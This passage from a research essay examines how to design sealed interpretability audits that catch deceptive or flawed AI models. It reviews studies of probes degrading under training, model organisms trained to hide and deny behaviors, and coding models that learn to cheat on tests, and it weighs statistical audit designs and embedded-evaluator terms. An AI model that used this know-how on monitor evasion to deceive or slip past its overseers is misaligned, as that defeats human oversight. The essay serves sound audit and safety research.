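Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. Checking that the probe still detects what it should is harder. Old labels for harmful prompts remain valid because a prompt is harmful whichever model receives it. But whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model that wrote it believes, so each candidate needs new labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack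 examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own.

### Choices made after seeing the candidate

Refitting the probe for every candidate keeps it current but gives the auditor new decisions. Suppose the auditor has probes for 40 layers, all fitted on other data, and may use any of five thresholds, which makes 200 possible detectors for each candidate. An auditor who looks at the sealed results before choosing a detector has 4,000 chances of a misleading score over 20 candidates. The counting bound then requires about 2,260 items instead of 1,200, as long as the developer never learns which detector the auditor chose.

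Fitting the probe on the sealed items is much worse. An activation in a mid-sized model is a list of about 4,000 numbers. A weighted sum with that many adjustable weights can separate 1,000 items perfectly under almost any labeling, including a random one. The probe would therefore classify every sealed item correctly even if it could not detect deception in new items.

Audits that rely on circuits leave even more to the auditor's judgment. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of analysis choices on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for one simple language task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit under a rule registered in advance. Conclusions about the circuit flipped at a rate of 0.73 as the choices varied, or 0.57 when the conclusions left out the circuit's size. An honest auditor could therefore pass or fail the same candidate, depending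 on the choices made.

One solution is to fix the recipe for building probes and let the probe itself change. Before the first consultation, the auditor writes down how to choose the layer, which open items to fit the probe on, and how to set the threshold. The auditor then builds a separate probe for each candidate without using the sealed items. The score is again a simple average over untouched items, so the counting bound applies. But if the recipe produces probes with a blind spot, it will do so for every candidate.

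### Training models against probes

Two experiments deliberately used probes in training and measured the effect on detection. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a small model that gave toxic answers to 23% of the test prompts. The model wrote five answers to each training prompt and was trained to prefer the least toxic answer to the most toxic one. A text classifier chose these two answers in one version of the experiment, and probes chose them in the others. Wehner and Fritz then measured AUC for probes kept out of training and for new probes fitted to the finished model.

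| What chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxicity figures come from 100 prompts and a single training run per row, so the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% could easily be chance. The AUC results are more surprising, because detection suffered most in the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences gives the model a reason to keep the features that the probe reads. With one run, this explanation is only a guess. Still, keeping a probe out of training may not be enough to keep it accurate.

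The other experiment, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), used much more training pressure and made probes the only signal for improving a model's behavior. It compared frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. For harmfulness, the researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a Mistral 7B model that had never learned to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B.

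Training against frozen probes reduced the probes' penalty to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. An auditor who used those probes would have seen perfect results from a model that still complied with harmful requests. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. Honesty under pressure, measured on 100 prompts, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The models kept at least 95% of their general ability at the checkpoints the researchers selected.

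The 0.75 is probably a little too high. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest honesty score and compared several kinds of probe, apparently on the same 100 prompts, so the best result includes some luck. The improvement in harmfulness also needs qualifying, because a low harmfulness score did not always mean a sensible response. The models almost never refused outright, and they often gave a harmless answer to a different question or produced disrupted text.

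In this setting, repeatedly refitting a probe did not make the models hard to probe, although Neel Nanda had predicted that it would. New linear probes fitted to the finished models reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The results fit Nanda's other prediction, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that refitting would probably make the technique more effective.

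The feared loss could still occur under stronger optimization, a possibility the paper leaves open. Its main detection test also used labeled examples of the same kind as those used to fit the probes. A high AUC on that test shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text. But an audit has to catch the lies that remain after training, and these may be the hardest to detect.

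### Training on a signal and selecting by it

Wehner and Fritz also tested the harsher method of putting a probe's score in the training objective. They trained the model on toxic comments while adding a penalty from a frozen probe. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Newly fitted probes did as well as before.

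When a probe only chooses between answers that the model has already written, training receives a ranking, not the exact direction that would lower the score. In the experiment with preferred answers, the probes used for choosing kept an AUC of at least 0.977. This is consistent with selection degrading probes less, but the two methods also used different objectives and data, so the comparison is weak. A reserved audit gives training even less information, since it returns one verdict for a whole run. The frozen-probe result shows how far a detector's score can diverge from behavior, but it probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen in an audit loop.

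Detectors that nobody trains against can still get worse. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, the research group Aether trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible tests. The reward included a penalty from one detector, either a probe or another language model that rated how suspicious the work looked, and the researchers tracked the others. Training against a probe made the language model monitors worse at separating cheating from honest work. Training against weak monitors made the probes worse, while training against a strong monitor made most other detectors better.

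In one run against a weak monitor, the AUC of the best unused monitor fell from 0.996 to 0.810, and the probes lost all ability to tell cheating from honest code. The probes read the model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so their failure came from changes in the text, not in the model's own activations. Eventually the probes scored even honest work as suspicious.

The Aether researchers used one model and one kind of task, and their error bars are wide. They found that cheating came to look less suspicious to unused detectors more often than it became indistinguishable from honest work, so resetting thresholds after training could help. Detectors also tended to get worse gradually, so checking a reserved detector several times during training might catch the decline early. But those checks could turn into optimization against the detector.

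### How often audits find a known flaw

All of this matters less if the detector was already very accurate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test how well auditing tools work. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained to deny it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

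With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to the target model's internals and used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped most on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools against the stronger kind of training. On the hardest models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

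At these rates, a pass would be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose an audit finds 46.9% of flawed models and never fails a sound one. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 1/0.531, or about 1.9. If one candidate in ten is sound, a pass raises the chance from 10% to about 17%. If the audit finds only 22.2% of flawed models, a pass raises the chance to only 12.5%. A real auditor would do worse, because nobody would say which of the ten guesses was right. Keeping the total risk from sampling error to 5% over 20 consultations is a small improvement by comparison.

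These figures may be too pessimistic for a current audit. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to make better use of the tools. An audit for one specific flaw is also easier than a search for an unknown one. But a benchmark in which every model has a hidden behavior can't measure how often the investigator would flag a sound model, and a pass is weaker evidence that a model is sound if sound models often fail.

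Tools that read activations also failed to help in a test on ordinary behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviors in a model's transcripts and tests their causes by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. They then asked AI predictors whether a particular edit would change a behavior. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictors.

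The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that their behaviors were simpler than those in system cards, where developers more often use such tools to judge what a model believed, so CHIVE doesn't show that the tools cannot detect deception. The result is a bigger problem for an audit meant to explain why a candidate failed, because the developer would act on a claim about causes. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in system cards have no comparison with a reader who saw only the transcript, and an auditor could easily add one.

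### Tuning an audit on model organisms

Auditors improve their tools by trying them on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately added flaw. In these tests, each organism counts as one item, however many prompts the auditor runs on it. If a tool finds half of all flaws, its score on 56 independent organisms would have a standard deviation of up to 6.7 percentage points. By the counting bound, auditors comparing 13 tools fixed in advance need about 280 organisms to keep any overstatement below ten points with 95% confidence. They need more if they redesign a tool after seeing each score. AuditBench has 56 organisms, but four share each behavior, so its effective size may be closer to 14 than to 56.

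Sheshadri and colleagues limited this problem by developing their tools on only 12 of the models, which covered six behaviors. But the benchmark's overall results cover all 14 behaviors, including those six. One of the paper's main examples of success is a sparse autoencoder that raised detection of a model's bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. That model was among the 12 used for development, so the result is weaker evidence than the same improvement would be on a model that wasn't.

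Tuning can also fit an audit to the way researchers make organisms. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on one narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations, even when the model reads unrelated text. Tuning could make an audit better at finding these traces without making it better at finding a flaw that arose in ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four white-box techniques and found that their success varied greatly with how researchers had trained the organism and was lower than earlier work suggested. This might partly explain the CHIVE result, because Karvonen and colleagues chose tools that had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models.

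Even the labels can be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, before using them. To pass, a model had to show its stated behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who tunes a tool on the other six may be training it to report behaviors that those models barely show.

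### The missing experiment

Limiting consultations could still reduce detector error, because each retraining is another chance to hide a flaw. Suppose each retraining has a 20% chance of removing the flaw, a 10% chance of hiding it from the audit, and a 70% chance of leaving it visible. Whichever round produces the first pass, there is a two in three chance that the flaw has been removed. A developer allowed one retraining releases a hidden flaw 10% of the time, compared with 33% for a developer who keeps retraining until the model passes. As in MacDermott's example, the limit helps only by preventing releases, unless hiding becomes more likely relative to repair in later rounds, for example because the developer has run out of good ideas.

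No published experiment appears to have measured this ratio or followed a reserved interpretability audit through repeated rounds of failure and retraining. The Aether study is the closest, but it covers single training runs. A commenter in the debate over training on detectors proposed a broader test on model organisms like those in AuditBench. Researchers would train against one of several methods of detecting misbehavior, then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at catching the remaining misbehavior.

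To answer the question about audits, the researchers would have to repeat this over many rounds, with one method sealed and the developer seeing only its verdicts. In each round they would record how often the detector fires on the sealed items and on new items of the same kind, and how often the model really misbehaves. A growing gap between the firing rates on sealed and new items would indicate adaptive overfitting, while a growing gap between the firing rate on new items and the rate of real misbehavior would indicate detector error. With 1,000 sealed items, 10,000 new ones and a firing rate near 10%, the standard deviation of the gap between sealed and new items is only about one percentage point.

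The second gap would take more work to close, because each loop ends in only one pass, which is either genuine or false. If a third of passes were false, researchers would need about 85 complete loops to measure that share to within ten percentage points. They would also need a comparison group of models retrained without verdicts, since probes can lose accuracy under ordinary training. This is feasible on small models, though the flaws would still be artificial.

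## Reusing one sealed audit or drawing fresh ones: a worked comparison

Until someone runs that experiment, an auditor has to plan for sampling error, which theory can bound, and guard against detector error as well as possible. The main choice is whether to keep one set of items sealed or draw new items for each candidate. For example, a company might want to release one model and expect to train at most 20 candidates before one passes. As in the running example, the auditor wants to fail every candidate whose true firing rate is 10% or more, and sets the pass line at 5%. The auditor accepts at most a 5% total chance of a false pass from sampling error. So *k* is 20, and ε and δ are both 0.05.

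### What each design costs

By the counting argument, one reused set needs about 1,200 items if the developer learns only the verdicts and the audit closes at the first pass. If the auditor draws a new set for each candidate, each candidate still gets a twentieth of the permitted error, or 0.25%. Each of the 20 sets therefore also needs about 1,200 items, for a total of about 24,000 items.

The extra items allow the auditor to show the developer everything about a used set, because no later candidate will face it. On a reused set, every bit in a failure report doubles the number of possible histories, which adds about 139 items. If each of the 19 possible failures comes with a report of *b* bits, and *b* is more than two or three, the requirement is close to:

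*n* ≈ [19*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²) ≈ 600 + 2,630*b*

This reaches 24,000 when *b* is about 8.9. Reuse needs less data with eight-bit reports, and fresh sets need less from nine bits upward. Nine bits can distinguish 512 messages, enough to report a score to the nearest fifth of a percentage point, and almost any written explanation contains more than nine bits. The break-even point does not depend on ε, because changing ε scales both requirements by the same factor. It depends only weakly on *k*, falling to about seven bits for five candidates and rising to 11 for 100.

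Some designs fall between these two.

| Design | What the developer learns after a failure | Items needed for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One set throughout | Only the verdict | 1,200 |
| Four sets, each used for up to five candidates | Only the verdict, then everything about a set once it is retired | 4,800 |
| One set, with three possible repairs declared in advance for each failure | Everything, but the developer must choose one of the three | 4,900 |
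| One set throughout | An eight-bit report | 21,700 |
| A new set for each candidate | Everything | 24,000 |
| One set throughout | A nine-bit report | 24,300 |

The four-set design seems to offer the best trade-off for a developer who needs explanations. After five failures, the auditor hands over the whole set and opens another. The developer gets a full account of what went wrong, but this requires 1,200 new items.

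The simple counting bound may overstate how much data reuse requires when reports are long, so nine bits is only the point where fresh sets start to need less data for a guarantee. The sharper inequality for low firing rates reduces the two main figures to about 360 and 7,200 but does not change the break-even point.

Reuse also saves less than the table suggests. The auditor tests each of the 20 candidates on 1,200 items under either design, which takes about 24,000 detector runs, so only the work of producing items differs. That difference may be large enough to decide between the designs if experts have to write and check every scenario, but it may be small if a language model can write enough independent ones. The auditor also needs fewer fresh sets if the developer succeeds early. If the fifth candidate passes, the auditor has used only 6,000 items.

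### Fresh items with an unchanged detector

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out rules for using fresh samples when nobody knows how many candidates there will be. The developer freezes each candidate before the auditor draws its items, and the *j*th candidate gets a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/*j*². These shares never add up to more than the total, however long the process lasts. If the auditor in the example used the whole of each share to test the firing rate, the first set would need about 700 items and the twentieth about 1,900. All 20 sets would need about 30,900 items, but this schedule needs fewer items than equal sets if a candidate passes within seven attempts. The count never restarts, even after a rejection or a change of strategy, because each restart would give the developer another 5% chance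 of a false pass.

Like any method based on fresh items, this one controls sampling error but does not improve the detector. Full reports on 19 failed candidates would show the developer how the detector responded to about 22,800 items. If each candidate had a true firing rate of 10%, about 2,280 of those would be hits. These responses are probably enough to train a good imitation of the detector, which the developer could use, deliberately or not, to shape the next candidate. If the flaw moves to where the detector cannot find it, the detector will miss it on new items too.

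In a simulation by Lonkar, extra data did little to help against a biased evaluator. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns tested ten candidates, about half of which were harmful and scored 10 points below the current system. When the evaluator overrated every candidate by 25 points, at least one harmful candidate passed in 2,997 campaigns, whether the rule used 5,000 items per candidate or 80,000.

Lonkar corrects for this by drawing a second sample for each candidate, comparing the everyday evaluator with a trusted one on it, and subtracting the largest bias consistent with the results. With this correction, no harmful candidate passed, but at 5,000 items the rule accepted only 65.7% of the good ones. Interpretability auditors could use the same method if they had a trusted way to tell whether a model was deceptive on a given item. As Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued, researchers lack examples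 of deception that they can label with confidence, so for now the correction is better suited to flaws that are easy to verify, such as code that cheats on its tests.

### Looking early and stopping at any time

Medical researchers often check a trial's results several times before it ends, and each check is another opportunity to declare a useless treatment effective. Alpha-spending, which Lonkar traces to work by Lan and DeMets in 1983, limits the total probability of that mistake to α. Before the trial starts, the researchers decide how much of α each check may use.

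This method assumes that the treatment stays the same while data accumulate, whereas in a reused audit the items stay the same and the candidate changes. It therefore applies most directly to repeated looks at one candidate, for example after 400, 800 and 1,200 items. Only an early pass uses any of the error budget, since a fail cannot be a false pass. On a reused set, the auditor should not reveal when the candidate failed. With three possible stopping points, there are three kinds of failure, and disclosing which one occurred would raise the number of items required from 1,200 to about 4,900.

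Anytime-valid methods need no schedule. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) treat a test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the auditor can stop whenever the results look convincing.

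In the running example, the auditor would bet against the hypothesis that a candidate's true firing rate is 10% or more. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, when the detector stays silent and by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, when it fires. At a true rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the auditor expects no profit. With an error allowance of 0.25% per candidate, a pass requires 400 units. A candidate that never sets off the detector reaches that total after 111 items. A candidate with a true rate of 2% needs about 150 items on average, and one with a rate of 4% needs about 250. A fixed-size audit needs about 360 items even with the sharper inequality.

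Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to a harder task, in which the auditor chooses each new test case after seeing the earlier results and looks for any sizable group of cases where the system performs badly. Their procedures sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But a pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor's search would eventually find a bad group whenever one exists. If the search is weak, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find one. The results are also a poor guide to how often the system fails on ordinary cases, because the auditor seeks out difficult ones.

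The guarantee holds when the auditor adapts the test cases to one fixed model, but it does not by itself cover new models that a developer adapts to old test cases. After retraining, the auditor must either start a new series of bets on fresh items or reuse the old items and count histories as before.

### Declaring every branch in advance

Another way to limit adaptation is to restrict what the developer may do with a report instead of what it contains. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studies a statistical office that has made an artificial version of a confidential dataset and must decide whether to release it. Before opening the protected audit data, the office fixes the candidates, analyses, tolerances and schedule. It may then respond to the results only by following branches it listed beforehand in enough detail for someone else to reproduce. Under this restriction, the number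 of items required grows with the logarithm of the number of branches.

Suppose the developer in the example writes down three possible repairs for each failure. After a failure, the auditor can disclose everything, because the report can affect only which of the three repairs the developer tries next. There are about 1.7 billion possible candidates over 20 rounds, and 4,900 items are enough to audit them all. The developer must complete the list before the audit opens, since a repair written after reading a report may incorporate details of the items.

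Nobody could plan 19 rounds of repairs for a frontier model in this way, but three rounds is more realistic. An audit of up to four candidates, with three declared repairs after each failure, needs about 1,340 items, compared with about 880 if the developer sees only verdicts. For a company that expects to need only a few attempts, full reports seem worth the 460 extra items.

The published record of *AuditLock* also shows how hard it is to prove that an audit was locked. Opoku and Banahene recorded their two main rounds in a local file protected by hashes (short codes that change if anyone edits the file), but they didn't publicly timestamp it until after the audits. They also disclose that someone opened one of their earlier audits once before it was locked. An auditor of AI models should publish the hash before the first consultation, so that outsiders don't have to trust the auditor's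 account of the order of events.

### A procedure for the sealed audit

These methods can be combined into a procedure for the imagined release.

1. **State what the audit estimates.** For example, it might estimate the share of scenarios of a stated kind in which a probe built by a stated recipe fires. The statement should also say what counts as one item. Opoku and Banahene simulated 50 blocks of 200 identical rows each. When they treated these as 10,000 independent rows, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so in fewer than 10% of runs.
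2. **Freeze the items, the detector recipe and the pass line.** The auditor publishes a hash of all three before seeing any candidate.
3. **Set *k* and the rule for closing the audit.** Every run on the sealed items counts, including informal ones. In a simulation by Opoku and Banahene with 1,000 items and unrelated candidates, a margin of error meant for one candidate held for all of them 92.6% of the time with ten candidates but only 49.4% with 100.
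4. **Test the audit on models with known answers.** A model organism with the flaw should fail clearly, and a sound model should pass. Opoku and Banahene now require their flawed control to be demonstrably outside the tolerance, not just to miss a pass. When they applied this rule to earlier studies, none of the controls in one group of five qualified.
5. **Log every disclosure.** Lonkar recommends recording which candidate the auditor tested, on which items, with which version of the evaluator, and whether any result reached the people or software designing candidates. The log should include hints and conversations as well as official verdicts.
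6. **Keep diagnostic audits separate.** The developer may run these as often as it likes, on other items and preferably with other detectors. The people who explain their findings to the developer should not have access to the sealed items.

The auditor's private records should also show whether each failed candidate was clearly flawed or had too little evidence to pass, because the auditor will need to know this when deciding whether to change the audit later.

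### When to retire a sealed set

Under the simplest design, the auditor retires the sealed items after the first pass or the twentieth consultation, whichever comes first. A leak should end their use sooner, because the original guarantee no longer applies once the developer sees some of the items or learns more about a result than the budget allowed. The auditor can recalculate the guarantee if the log shows exactly how many bits leaked. If the amount is unknown, it is safer to start again with new items.

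Opoku and Banahene offer a much looser limit, based on an attack that reconstructs hidden labels from exact averages. With 200 to 800 audit rows, their best method recovered every label once there were about 60% as many queries as rows. They conclude that an audit is used up after roughly *n*/2 precise adaptive answers, which would be 600 for the set in the example, far more than the twenty verdicts. At that point an attacker can break the audit completely, so an auditor should not treat the figure as a safe number of uses.

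The same experiments show that the precision of the answers matters as well as their number. Slight rounding hardly delayed the attack. Rounding to steps of 1/√*n*, which is 0.05 for 400 rows, on a scale from −1 to 1 almost always prevented complete recovery, even with more queries than rows.

Before discarding a set, the auditor can check for overfitting by running the first and last candidates on both the old and new items. The developer trained the first candidate before hearing any verdict, so if it scores differently on the two sets, the new items are probably easier or harder. If the last candidate has improved much more on the old items than on the new ones, it has probably overfitted to the old items. With 1,200 items in each set, only a difference of several percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

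If the detector's workings have leaked, new items don't help, and the auditor also has to replace the detector with one the developer has not studied, ideally one that fails on different models.

### Who can hold the audit

The holder must have access to each candidate's internals and be willing to withhold the reasons for a failure from the people who most want them. A separate team inside the company could do this, but an outside holder is more credible because the team's employer benefits from a pass. Verification servers in official statistics already work much like this. According to Opoku and Banahene, users of one US Census Bureau product develop their programs on synthetic data and then ask the bureau's staff to run them on the confidential data. The staff review the output before releasing it.

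AI companies have recently started to give outside evaluators much deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the main terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

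Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (early November 2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI followed later that month, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive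 conversation. One critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had made the same point in September.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited chains of thought. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, receives the report before publication, and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

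Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

All of these terms concern what the evaluators may see or what the public may read, and none limits what the developer learns from the findings. If anything, the arrangements encourage developers to learn as much as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Goodfire's work is the closest to an interpretability audit, since Goodfire will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. But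 OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and they will use the findings to make improvements. That makes it a useful diagnostic audit, but it could not also serve as a sealed one.

The same evaluators could hold a sealed audit under an additional agreement, though some of the current terms would make this harder. Transluce's staff work on devices that OpenAI provides, and METR's researchers use laptops issued by Anthropic, so sealed items stored there would be on the developer's own equipment. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models. Failed candidates are normally never released, so the public might not learn how many failed before one passed, although that number can greatly change how much evidence a pass provides. The board committee could still receive the count, but a better agreement would let the evaluator publish it without describing the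 models.

### Whether secrecy slows repairs

Rules that withhold the reasons for a failure may make the fault last longer than it needs to. An auditor might discover that a model deceives its users but tell the developer only that the model failed, when it may already be doing harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally, long before release. A sealed audit of finished candidates does not address these risks, so a company that relied on it alone would find many problems too late.

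Separate diagnostic audits resolve most of this objection. The developer can run them throughout training, see every result and fix the flaws they reveal, and use the sealed audit only on candidates that seem ready. Common flaws will usually appear in both, so the developer will rarely need the sealed results to find their cause.

The decision is difficult when a serious fault appears only in the sealed audit. The auditor should still tell the developer what it found, especially if anyone is already using the model. In the example, this means replacing the sealed set with 1,200 new items, a small burden compared with leaving a dangerous fault in place or training another frontier model without knowing about it. Disclosure does more damage if it also reveals how the detector works, because there may be no good replacement for the detector. The auditor can reduce that damage by describing the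 model's behavior and the situations that trigger it, without giving the developer the probe or its readings.
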